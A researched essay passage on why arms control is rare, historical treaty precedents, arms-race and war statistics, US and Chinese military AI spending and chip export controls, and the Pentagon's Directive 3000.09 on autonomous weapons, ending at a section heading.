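An arms race costs both sides a lot and often leaves neither any safer, so both should prefer a deal that keeps them equally strong for less money. Such deals are rare, usually explained by each side's fear that the other will cheat. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that this explanation is incomplete, because a state could prove its honesty by admitting enough inspectors. The paper argues that inspectors who see enough to prove compliance may also see things that would help their own country win a war, a problem it calls the transparency–security trade-off.

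In one model of arms control, a state might arm in secret while another monitors it. Monitoring has to be good enough that the first state wouldn't gain by cheating, but it must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would gain more by attacking, or by arming itself, than by keeping the deal.

Suppose a secret programme costs 1 and has a 20% chance of producing a weapon worth 40 to the cheater. Cheating then brings an average gain of 7, before any penalty. Suppose also that the deal saves the two sides 10 by preventing an arms race, and that the cheater can lose all 10 if the other side finds out. The risk of discovery must then be at least 70% to deter cheating. The rival will learn of the weapon anyway in the 20% of cases in which the programme succeeds, so monitoring has to catch at least 62.5% of the failed attempts. If spies and satellites can catch that many, the deal needs no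 inspections. If only inspectors can, whether a deal is possible depends on what else they would see.

A government's refusal of inspections is weak evidence that it is cheating. Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction after the mid-1990s, yet it kept obstructing inspectors. Inspections could reveal how Saddam Hussein was protected, because he lived in the palaces that were big enough to hide weapons work, and the office that had concealed the weapons programmes was also in charge of his personal security. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials took his obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

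Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit than equally powerful cyber weapons, because a warship is large and looks different from a civilian ship. The software in an autonomous weapon is more like a cyber weapon than a warship. An inspector checking whether a drone needs a human's permission to fire would have to read its code, and might then learn what the drone recognises as a target and how to fool it. The next software update could also make the inspector's findings out of date.

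### Bans on weapons that had not yet proved useful

At the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, states agreed not to drop projectiles or explosives from balloons for five years. Balloons of the time drifted with the wind, so they endangered bystanders and were of little use to armies. An American delegate, Captain Crozier, proposed the time limit because he expected the technology to improve. Ted Richard, a US military lawyer, recounts this history in the Lieber Institute's *Modern Attack Balloons and the 1907 Hague Balloons Declaration* (2026).

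By the second conference in 1907, crews could steer airships. France, then the leading air power, opposed renewing the ban, and Germany, Russia, Italy and Japan did not sign the new declaration. Britain and the United States, which had hardly any military aircraft, accepted it. The renewed ban applied only if every country in a war had joined it, so it did not take effect in either world war. In 1942 the US War Department announced that the declaration "is not binding and will not be observed". Neither the United States nor China has formally withdrawn from it.

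Airminded's *Ban the airship* (2010) reproduces an early British appeal that urged governments to ban air weapons "before great vested interests have formed". The balloon ban was early enough, but it lapsed once aircraft became useful. However, the 1907 conference extended an older, general rule against attacking undefended towns to attack "by any means whatsoever", so the rule came to cover aircraft too.

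The 1995 ban on blinding lasers has fared much better. *AI and Arms Control*, a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, counts it as a case in which arms control worked remarkably well. Armies gave up little by accepting the ban, since they have many other ways to stop an enemy soldier. It covers lasers designed to blind people permanently, but armies may still use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs and damage equipment, even if these sometimes blind someone by accident. The two cases suggest that an early ban lasts if armies can still easily do without the weapon, which is more likely for a narrow use of AI than for autonomous weapons in general.

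### Weapons that rivals could count

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 stopped a race in battleships. According to the reference publisher EBSCO, the treaty allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of capital ships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* explains that Japan's chief delegate accepted the smaller share partly because the Americans would also have to shrink their fleet.

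The treaty had no inspectors and needed none, because battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and spies and newspapers could count them. The same governments failed to limit aircraft and armies, because a factory that made civilian planes could quickly switch to bombers. Inspectors had checked such things in defeated Germany, but Britain refused to admit them. It feared that France would discover how low British military stocks had fallen and stop trusting Britain's promise to defend it.

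The interwar naval treaties held back spending on large warships for more than a decade, though navies began competing in cruisers instead. In January 1936 Japan walked out of talks on renewing the treaties. The U.S. Naval Institute notes that American and British leaders were not alarmed, because they were sure they could win a new race.

Serious nuclear arms control began after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 frightened both superpowers, according to AFSA's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control Negotiations*. Disagreement over inspections shaped the negotiations that followed. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to enforce a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. The treaty the two states signed that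 year did not ban underground tests.

Coe and Vaynman find the same pattern in later talks. A proposed freeze on missiles failed in 1964, but the SALT I talks succeeded in 1972, after satellites had become good enough to count missile silos. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 covered mobile missiles, which satellites could miss. The United States first demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it could not safely accept them on its own territory, and the negotiators eventually limited inspectors' access. American officials also devised a sensor for the exit of a missile factory that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one. Better technology can therefore ease the trade-off, but software is far harder to classify than a missile leaving a factory.

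Fear of war was only one motive for these agreements. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that the superpowers also used arms control to protect their joint dominance over other states. John Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) finds that governments have often sought disarmament, stability and advantage in the same negotiation, as the Nixon administration did with the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. Rivals can therefore agree to legal limits while still competing, but they may withdraw when their interests change. The United States withdrew from the missile-defence treaty in 2002 and from the INF Treaty in 2019. It accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty and complained that China, which had never joined, was free to build the missiles the treaty banned.

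### Rules that failed in war or in secret

A 1936 protocol required submarines to put a merchant ship's passengers and crew in a safe place before sinking it, unless the ship resisted or refused to stop. Lifeboats counted as safe only in suitable weather and close to land or another ship. To obey, a submarine usually had to surface and give up its main protection. During the Second World War, Britain armed merchant ships, had them report submarines' positions and told them to ram submarines if they could. The International Military Tribunal at Nuremberg declined to convict the German admiral Karl Dönitz for attacks on these armed ships.

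The International Military Tribunal found that Dönitz had broken the protocol by ordering submarine crews not to rescue survivors. His lawyers argued that rescue was too dangerous, but the judges answered that a commander who could not rescue a ship's crew had to let the ship go. They did not base his sentence on these breaches, because Britain had ordered its own forces to sink all vessels at night in the Skagerrak, a strait off Denmark, and the United States had waged unrestricted submarine warfare in the Pacific.

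Harbin, a Navy lawyer, notes in *Sinking the “Fellowship of the Sea”* that the rule still formally binds the United States but that China never signed it. The US Navy's handbook allows exceptions where rescue would endanger the submarine or prevent it from completing its mission. Harbin warns that keeping unrealistic rules undermines respect for the law. A rule that a human must approve every strike could come under similar pressure if an enemy jammed the radio link to an army's drones, because obeying the rule would mean not using the drones.

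The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 failed to stop a member from secretly building biological weapons in peacetime. It banned their development and stockpiling but created no inspectorate. The Soviet Union joined and then expanded its weapons programme, hiding much of it in supposedly civilian institutes. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. President Boris Yeltsin of Russia acknowledged the programme in 1992.

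Checking compliance was hard because, as Daley points out, the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. Later talks on inspections failed partly for this reason and partly because of disputes over trade secrets, defensive research and export controls. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington tends to keep observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped, to protect the process. The Soviet case supports that worry. But the United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, before the treaty existed, so it did not give them up because of a Soviet promise. The treaty also remained in force after the Soviet breach, and no government today openly claims a right to such weapons.

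### A ban without the great powers

In the 1990s, campaigners thought the CCW's limits on landmines were too weak. Canada and other governments negotiated outside the CCW to avoid its consensus rule, and in 1997 more than 120 states signed a treaty banning anti-personnel mines. China, Russia and the United States did not join. The treaty still influenced some outsiders, including the United States, which largely stopped laying such mines. Some campaigners want to do the same for autonomous weapons if the Geneva talks fail.

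In 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the Mine Ban Treaty. All five border Russia, which had never joined the treaty and was using mines in Ukraine. They left because of the threat from Russia rather than a new technology, but a treaty on autonomous weapons without the United States and China could also lose members that felt threatened by a state outside it.

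### Whether arms races lead to war

War strained the submarine rules more than peacetime competition had, so it matters for the law whether arms races make war more likely. Political scientists have tested this by counting how many confrontations between states became wars. Miller (2025) reviews the main results and adds his own test.

Michael Wallace began the debate in 1979 when he reported that 82% of confrontations preceded by an arms race became wars, compared with 4% of the others. Critics could not reproduce his measure of an arms race, and most of his evidence came from the world wars, which he had split into many separate cases. When Paul Diehl redid the analysis in 1983, the gap was small enough to be chance. Susan Sample's *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997) tested several measures and sets of disputes and found a link each time, even without the contested world-war cases.

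| Study | Confrontations | Became wars after an arms race | Became wars without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace (1979) | 99 | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl (1983) | 86 | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample (1997), one of several tests | 257 | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |
| Miller (2025) | 2,324 | 20 of 95 (21%) | 180 of 2,229 (8%) |

In Sample's test, 14 of the 53 arms races became wars, compared with about six if arms races made no difference. Miller finds a similar result in a larger set of confrontations between rivals, but warns that his measure of military build-ups is provisional.

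A link between arms races and war does not show that arming causes war, because states may arm when they already expect to fight. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, ask whether the connection is direct, indirect or spurious. It would be spurious if, for example, a territorial dispute caused both the arms race and the war. *The Outcomes of Military Buildups* finds that territorial disputes are much more likely to escalate than others under almost all circumstances, and that mutual build-ups raise the risk of escalation between two major powers. Both findings are worrying for the United States and China, given the dispute over Taiwan.

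Even so, in every study after Wallace's, roughly three-quarters or more of the confrontations that followed an arms race did not become wars. The studies start from confrontations, so they cannot show how often an arms race leads to one. They measure conventional military build-ups, and Miller doubts how well such evidence applies today. A race between AI companies would not appear in this data unless it increased military spending or forces.

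### How far the precedents apply to AGI

Large data centres, like shipyards, are hard to hide, but as Brundage pointed out, outsiders cannot easily tell what they are used for. Records of how the chips were used would help, but Daley warns that they could also reveal which sites support national-security work and how fast a country could mobilise its computing power. Better AI would help inspectors find a hidden training run, but also extract secrets from harmless-looking records.

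AI's many civilian uses create a problem that the powers also faced when they considered limits on aircraft and armies in the 1920s. Coe and Vaynman point out that governments could have made limits on mechanised forces easier to check by banning all motor vehicles, but at an enormous cost to their economies. Banning AI in offices and hospitals to keep it out of armies would be just as unattractive. *AI and Arms Control* therefore argues that a ban on all military AI is infeasible but that rules on particular uses may be possible. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) also predicts that arms control for AI in general will fail, but argues that states might be able to limit the development of superintelligence.

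Private ownership could make inspection easier. Coe and Vaynman expect inspectors to learn fewer military secrets at a civilian company than at an army base. That advantage shrinks as AI companies take on defence work, and the companies also have trade secrets to protect. Open societies are also easier to monitor from outside than closed ones, so during the Cold War the United States pressed for inspections and the Soviet Union resisted them. China's secrecy could produce a similar dispute.

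Governments may also tolerate less inspection of AI than they did of nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) predicts that they will, because they are less worried about the dangers of AI. A serious AI accident or crisis could change that, as the Cuban missile crisis did for nuclear weapons, but the US and China would first have to get through it without a war.

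## Spending, chips and procurement in the two countries

Spending is the closest available measure of military AI, which can't be counted the way rival navies counted each other's battleships in the 1920s. Budgets and contracts can show whether armed forces are buying AI, but they seldom record why. The American figures are detailed but hard to add up, and China publishes no total for military AI.

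### What the Pentagon asked for

The Pentagon first gave autonomy its own line in its budget request for fiscal year 2026 (October 2025 to September 2026). A senior official quoted in DefenseScoop's *Billions for new uncrewed systems and drone-killing tech* put the line at $13.4 billion. According to Defense Daily's *DoD Says Budget Request Includes $13 Billion For Autonomy And Related Systems*, this included $9.4 billion for aircraft, $1.7 billion for uncrewed boats, $734 million for underwater craft and $210 million for ground vehicles.

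That total depends heavily on what officials counted as autonomy. They added up 348 separate budget lines to reach it (Sherman, 2025, *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request*), and they included remotely operated systems, which a person steers and which may contain little AI.

The request for fiscal year 2027 was far larger. The Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, lists $58.5 billion for AI and joint command systems and $54.0 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems, out of $1.45 trillion in all. These are the main items:

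| Item | Request | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| "Sovereign AI Arsenal" | $46.0 billion | Data centres and portable computing units for the armed forces |
| Applying AI | $6.8 billion | Putting in-house and commercial AI into equipment and office work |
| Maven Smart System and Joint Fires Network | $2.3 billion | Software that connects sensors, commanders and weapons |
| AI research | $2.2 billion | New methods for military and business uses |
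| Drone Dominance: drones | $39.2 billion | Buying drones, expanding factories, supplying and training units |
| Drone Dominance: defences | $14.4 billion | Protecting more than 250 sites against drones |

The Pentagon gave mostly practical reasons for the drone purchases and the data centres. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) attributes the drone purchases to "lessons learned from recent conflicts" and justifies the data centres on the grounds that buying clusters of AI chips piecemeal is wasteful. It refers to rivalry in general phrases, such as a wish to "stay ahead of our adversaries", and does not mention AGI in the case for either programme. An official told DefenseScoop (2026) that the drone money would go into existing systems. A further $2.4 billion for "AI-Enabled Deterrence" is classified, so its purpose could be different.

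China does figure in the budget as a whole, where deterring it in the western Pacific is one of the four main aims the Department of War sets out. An American planner could therefore want drones because of China without thinking about Chinese AGI at all.

### What Congress may pay for

The Defense Autonomous Working Group (DAWG) is a small office that tests drones with American commandos. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reports that the request would raise the group's budget from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion, about 240 times as much.

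Most of that money may never arrive. The Congressional Research Service lists drones and AI among the priorities for which the administration sought "mandatory" funds, which would come from a separate $350 billion bill under reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority. The entire AI Arsenal and Drone Dominance programme depend on that bill. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure* reports that the Arsenal's procurement line had received nothing in either of the two previous years.

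Trump renewed his call for the bill on 12 November 2026, though *Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package* (Rainey, 2026) describes the full request as a long shot. A week later Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said a bill of that size was "not going to happen", according to *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (Newsroom America, 2026). Without the bill, the autonomy request falls from $54.0 billion to $14.8 billion, slightly above the $13.4 billion of the year before.

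Senators have offered a partial substitute. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a summary of the draft spending bill, includes $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them, including an additional $3 billion for DAWG. That is a small fraction of the request but more than 13 times DAWG's 2026 budget. The committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* justifies the bill by citing the combined threat from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Even an enacted budget can overstate what a military has bought. The statement criticises the Pentagon for having committed only half of the money from the 2025 reconciliation law almost a year after Congress passed it.

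Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that if the bill failed, officials would consider how many expensive traditional weapons to give up for cheap autonomous ones (Freedberg, 2026, *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*). This is better evidence of what the Pentagon wants than a request for extra money, because a department is much less willing to give up a favoured weapon than to ask for more funds.

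War can also take money away from AI. American forces buy most of their command software from the same accounts that pay for training and maintenance, and the 2026 war with Iran drained those accounts. In June the White House asked Congress for an emergency $87.6 billion. In *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, Lackey (2026) points out that the request contained no dedicated money for the AI software that Trump had ordered the armed forces to adopt that month. Lackey's employer, Onebrief, sells such software and would gain from a new budget line, as he acknowledges.

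### Contracts with AI companies

In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office announced contracts with Anthropic, Google and xAI, a month after a similar one with OpenAI, according to Breaking Defense (2025). The official announcement, reprinted in Intelligence Community News' *CDAO partners with frontier AI companies*, set a ceiling of $200 million for each company. The companies were to develop agentic systems, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

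The four contracts are worth at most $800 million, about 6% of the 2026 autonomy request. Companies that raise tens of billions of dollars from private investors do not need that money to build AGI, but the contracts confirm that models built for the civilian market are moving into military use. GenAI.mil, a Pentagon portal for its own staff, started with Google's Gemini in December 2025. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined it the following August. American forces also used a version of Grok inside the Maven Smart System during the war with Iran. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes close cooperation between the military and all four companies, based on records that Biddle's news site, The Intercept, sued to obtain.

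The Pentagon ended its contract with Anthropic in 2026 after a dispute over the company's restrictions on military use of its models. In September officials expected to finish moving all classified AI work to other suppliers within weeks, Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. Anthropic's objections had little effect on how much AI the military used, because its competitors were willing to sell.

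### What Chinese tenders reveal

China announced a defence budget of about 1.78 trillion yuan for 2025, or roughly $245 billion. The official figure grew by just over 7% each year from 2022 to 2025. Outside estimates are higher. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute put Chinese military spending in 2024 at $314 billion, about a third above the official figure.

Beijing publishes few details of its defence budget beyond the total, and no figure for AI. One reason is secrecy about military capabilities. Another is military-civil fusion, the policy of sharing technology between civilian and military organisations. Under this policy, a university, civilian ministry or state-owned company may fund militarily useful research, which would not appear even in a detailed defence budget.

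Researchers have studied AI procurement by China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), through the notices it posts when it looks for suppliers or awards contracts. The most useful study of who sells AI to the PLA is *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It covers 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded between January 2023 and December 2024. It identifies 1,560 winning organisations and examines closely the 338 that won at least twice.

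CSET found that 11 of the 15 organisations with the most contracts were state-owned enterprises or research institutes tied to the defence sector. But it also identified a large group of "nontraditional vendors", two-thirds of them founded after 2010. Together these vendors won 764 contracts, more than either the state-owned enterprises or the research institutions. Many of them advertise products for both civilian and military customers.

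*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines thousands of the PLA's requests for proposals from the same two years. It focuses on AI for command, communications, surveillance and targeting, which is roughly what the American Maven system covers. The requests show what the PLA hoped to buy, and some of the products may never have worked or even existed.

These studies do not give a reliable rate of growth. An earlier one from CSET found 343 AI contracts among more than 66,000 procurement records from 2020, or about one in 200. Comparing that with the later count of 2,857 contracts in two years would suggest that annual purchases had quadrupled, but the researchers used different collections of records. *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (2025), from Datenna, a company that sells such data, reports only 1,617 AI tenders among more than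 850,000 records since 2020. Datenna searched for two Chinese words meaning "smart" and "intelligence", a method that can include a smart canteen and miss a targeting system that the army described in other words.

All these studies count notices rather than money spent, and they leave out secret purchases. They show that the PLA is buying AI from a wide range of suppliers, but not how much it spends or whether it would have bought less if the United States had no AI companies.

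### Private investment and computing power

Private investment in AI is far larger than these military sums, at least in the United States. Stanford University's AI Index put private investment in AI companies in 2024 at $109.1 billion in the United States and $9.3 billion in China. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because it leaves out much of what Chinese state funds invest and everything that large companies spend on their own projects.

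Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spent well over $300 billion on capital investment in 2025, much of it on computing for AI. Alibaba, one of China's largest cloud companies, announced in February 2025 that it would invest 380 billion yuan, about $52 billion, over three years. The Pentagon's $46.0 billion request for its AI Arsenal is less than a sixth of what the four American companies invested in 2025.

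Computing power matters more than money for training advanced models, but estimates of it are rougher. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated that in March 2025 the United States had about 75% of the performance of the AI supercomputers in its database and China about 15%. The database covered only an estimated 10–20% of the world total, and Chinese owners have had good reason to stop publicising their machines. These shares also don't measure how much computing each country's companies can use, since a Chinese firm can, for example, rent it in Malaysia.

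Epoch AI also found that companies owned about 80% of the computing power in its database in 2025, up from 40% in 2019. The organisations best placed to build AGI are therefore selling mainly to civilian customers. This supports the claim that American companies, which are plainly trying to outspend one another, are in a race, but it is weak evidence of a race between the two governments. The Chinese totals look more like those of a country trying to keep up cheaply than those of one putting everything into reaching AGI first.

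### How to test for an arms race in spending

Between the world wars, the British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson wrote equations for how rivals in an arms race respond to each other. In his model, the yearly change in country A's military spending is

change in A = *k* × B − *a* × A + *g*

where A and B are the two countries' spending. The number *k* measures how strongly A responds to B, *a* measures how much the burden of its existing spending holds A back, and *g* stands for every other motive. B has an equation of the same form with its own numbers. If *k* is above zero for both countries, they are in an arms race. If it is zero for both, each is arming for its own reasons, however fast the totals rise.

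Rising totals alone cannot reveal *k*. Suppose that country A adds $10 billion a year to its drone budget because its generals are studying a war elsewhere. Country B adds $5 billion a year because its economy is growing and its army gets a fixed share. The two budgets rise in perfect step even though neither government has looked at the other's. Now suppose instead that B is racing, and each year adds half of whatever A added the year before. In billions of dollars:

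| Year | A's budget | B's budget if it ignores A | B's budget if it responds to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| 4 | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| 5 | 70 | 25 | 35 |

The two versions of B are identical for four years and diverge only after A's spending jumps by an unusual $30 billion in year 4. A researcher therefore needs to find sudden changes in one country's spending and check whether the other country's spending departs from its usual path soon afterwards. The cause of the sudden change must also affect only the first country, because a foreign war that impressed both armies could make it look as though one had copied the other.

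No published study appears to have run this test on American and Chinese spending on military AI, and the data would hardly allow it. The American budget line for autonomy has existed for only two budget cycles. China has no such line, and the tender studies cover too little time and differ too much to form a series. China's official defence budget covers many years, and there is no obvious response to American AI in its steady growth of about 7%. That proves little, since a government can move a lot of money to AI without changing the total.

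If Congress funded the American request for 2027, the increase would be large enough to test whether Chinese spending responds to American spending. But the Pentagon attributes the request to lessons from recent conflicts, which Chinese officers have also been watching, so a rise in Chinese spending could be a response to those conflicts instead.

### The chip controls from 2022 to 2026

There is much clearer evidence of one government acting against the other's AI in trade policy. American export controls aim directly at China's ability to train advanced models, and Washington has revised them repeatedly:

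- **October 2022:** The Commerce Department required a licence to sell China chips above set thresholds for processing power and for the speed at which chips exchange data. It also restricted chip-making equipment. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version with slower connections that stayed within the limits.
- **October 2023:** New thresholds closed that gap and stopped sales of the H800. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has much less processing power but is good at running models that a developer has already trained.
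- **December 2024:** The department restricted more types of equipment and blacklisted more companies throughout China's chip supply chain.
- **January 2025:** In its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Framework. It let close allies buy freely, capped sales to most other countries and kept the ban on China, partly to stop Chinese firms from getting chips through third countries.
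- **April and May 2025:** The Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, and Nvidia reported a loss of $5.5 billion as a result. In May the administration withdrew the diffusion rule just before its main requirements were due to take effect.
- **July and August 2025:** It allowed the H20 again, in return for 15% of the revenue.
- **December 2025 and January 2026:** Trump approved sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power, for a 25% share. The Commerce Department then replaced its near-automatic refusals with case-by-case review for such chips.

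Critics dispute whether the government may lawfully take such a share, but policy has clearly changed direction. A government convinced that the race for AGI was nearly over would be unlikely to let its rival buy better chips in return for a share of the proceeds. Supporters of the sales argue that Chinese developers who depend on Nvidia are less likely to build up a domestic competitor, so the policy could also be a different strategy for winning the race.

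### The argument over the controls

Training an advanced model takes huge numbers of chips, which few companies can make. Supporters of the controls argue that limiting China's supply should therefore slow its developers without touching most other trade. Some supporters have openly military aims. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in 2024 that democracies should block or delay their adversaries' access to chips and use their lead in AI to achieve "robust military superiority". Others point to what the PLA is buying. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China’s Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (2026), for example, relies on Chinese military tenders.

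Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, makes the opposite case in *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a mid-2025 essay in The Cairo Review. He traces the controls to "compute governance", which safety researchers first developed to prevent anyone from misusing AI. He argues that around 2021 and 2022, officials and think tanks in Washington turned it into a policy for holding back China because they believed the first country to reach AGI would gain a decisive strategic advantage.

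Triolo thinks this belief is doing more harm than Chinese AI. He estimates that the controls have cost chip companies hundreds of billions of dollars, and China has retaliated by restricting exports of rare earths and other critical minerals. The controls have also made it harder to include Chinese companies in work on AI safety, and no global rules can succeed without those companies. His most serious warning is about Taiwan and its chip factories. If Beijing believed that American companies were close to AGI and that China could not buy the same chips, it might move against the island when it otherwise would not.

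He also denies that the controls restrict China's military. All the Chinese companies that build the most advanced models are civilian, he writes, with "little or no links to China's military", and no army would send sensitive data to a foreign cloud service. But CSET found that hundreds of the PLA's AI contracts went to vendors outside the traditional defence sector, so civilian and military suppliers are less separate than he suggests. Still, a small firm that sells the army image-recognition software doesn't necessarily develop frontier models, and the PLA can use models that Chinese companies have released for anyone to download. The contracts don't show how much the army would lose if those companies had fewer chips.

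Triolo proposes replacing the controls with direct talks on AGI between the two governments and a revival of the international safety meetings that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. He would also loosen restrictions on chips for running models, bring Chinese firms into industry safety groups and encourage developers to publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Publishing weights would make progress easier to see, but it would also give every army access to the same models, a drawback he gives little attention.

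### Did the controls slow China down?

Both camps cite DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose models surprised American competitors in late 2024 and early 2025. Triolo thinks it shows that Chinese developers can keep up despite the controls, and he notes that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, now thinks the controls sped up Chinese progress. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, drew the opposite lesson, saying that with unlimited computing power DeepSeek "might become a closer competitor". Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, so Clark had a commercial interest in the controls, while Nvidia has at least as large an interest in ending them.

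The details do not clearly favour either side. DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rules. Its success is therefore better evidence of the gap in those rules than of how well the stricter later rules work. The company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that its problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. He had little reason to flatter American policy, so his statement is good evidence that the controls hurt. But the shortage of chips may also have pushed DeepSeek's engineers to find the efficient methods that made the company famous.

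The shrinking gap between American and Chinese models, which Abiri used to argue against deregulation, also does not show whether the chip controls slowed China, because the gap might have shrunk faster without them. Nobody can observe how China would have done with free access to chips, and smuggling makes it harder to judge how it has done under the controls.

China's policy of self-reliance in chips began before the American export controls of 2022. China set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014 with about 139 billion yuan, then added a second round of 204 billion in 2019 and a third of 344 billion in 2024. The third round kept to the five-year interval, but it was also the largest, and American restrictions may have helped to make it so. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with an advanced Chinese-made chip that many American officials had thought the controls would prevent. Chinese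 factories have still struggled to make the best AI chips in large numbers, because they can't buy the most advanced Dutch chip-making machines.

After Washington allowed sales of the H20 chip to China again in 2025, Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying it. If export controls alone had driven China's search for domestic chips, that search should have slackened when Washington relaxed them. By then Chinese leaders had probably concluded that a supplier who had cut them off once could do so again.

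Here the two governments do respond to each other, as Richardson's model requires. The United States restricts chip exports, China restricts mineral exports and pays for factories, and each cites the other's last move as justification. But these measures concern industrial capacity rather than weapons, and they help an army only if someone decides to put the chips to military use.

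## What the two countries' military doctrines and policies say

Military doctrine, the official teaching on how to fight, and policies on what officers may buy and use partly determine whether chips and AI models end up in weapons. The United States publishes much of its doctrine and policy, including its main rule on autonomous weapons. China publishes broad plans and speeches, and its officers debate future war in military journals, but it has not published a comparable rule.

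### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The American rule on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023. The revision, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), requires that weapons let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase also used in the original, *DoDD 3000.09* (Department of Defense, 2012).

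As Providence's *How Much Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons Is Necessary* (2024) points out, Pentagon policy has never required a human to approve every strike, an arrangement known as keeping a "human in the loop". Many people read the policy that way, and officials often assure audiences that it does require this. A commander can also exercise judgement by deciding where, when and against what kind of target to switch a weapon on.

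Under the directive, an autonomous weapon selects its own targets, while a semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. Three invented examples show how the rules work:

| Weapon | What the human decides | Category | Extra senior review |
|---|---|---|---|
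| A drone that follows one column of tanks and times its own dive | Which column to attack | Semi-autonomous | No |
| A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles while a sailor watches | When to switch it on, and whether to stop it | Operator-supervised autonomous | No |
| A drone that searches an area for an hour and attacks any tank of a certain model | The area, the time and the model | Autonomous | Yes, twice |

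The third weapon could kill the crew of a tank that no human had seen, and the directive allows it if it passes review. Three senior officials must approve it before formal development, and three must approve it before units receive it. Both groups include the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The officials check that the weapon will finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else break off or ask an operator. They also check the testing, the risk to anything that is not a target, and the legal review.

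A substantial change to the weapon's algorithms, targets or surroundings requires a new senior review. This partly solves the problem of software that changes after lawyers have approved it, though officials still have to judge which changes are substantial.

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons bans no type of weapon, but the belief that it does is widespread even inside the Pentagon, according to an article in Lawfare. A former official whose office rewrote the directive recalls in War on the Rocks that campaigners imagined a secret stock of killer robots, while many insiders thought autonomous weapons were prohibited. For a decade, the directive may therefore have held back American weapons designers more than its wording required.

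The directive also has large gaps. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". Mines, cyber weapons and systems that are not weapons fall outside the directive, so software that only proposes targets may not be covered. *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, adds that the directive does not bind the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticises the Pentagon for keeping ambiguities from the 2012 version, including the phrase about "appropriate" human judgement. The directive does not define "appropriate", so it is hard to say when an officer has broken the rule.

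An official quoted by DoD ManTech, a Pentagon website, called the 2023 revision "a clarification, not a major change". The central standard stayed the same, even though rivalry with China had grown much sharper since 2012 and Washington had imposed the first broad chip controls three months earlier. This suggests that rivalry doesn't automatically loosen the rules. The former official also cites the war in Ukraine as a reason for the revision, because it had shown the value of weapons that keep working when the enemy jams their radio link.

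### American strategy in 2025 and 2026

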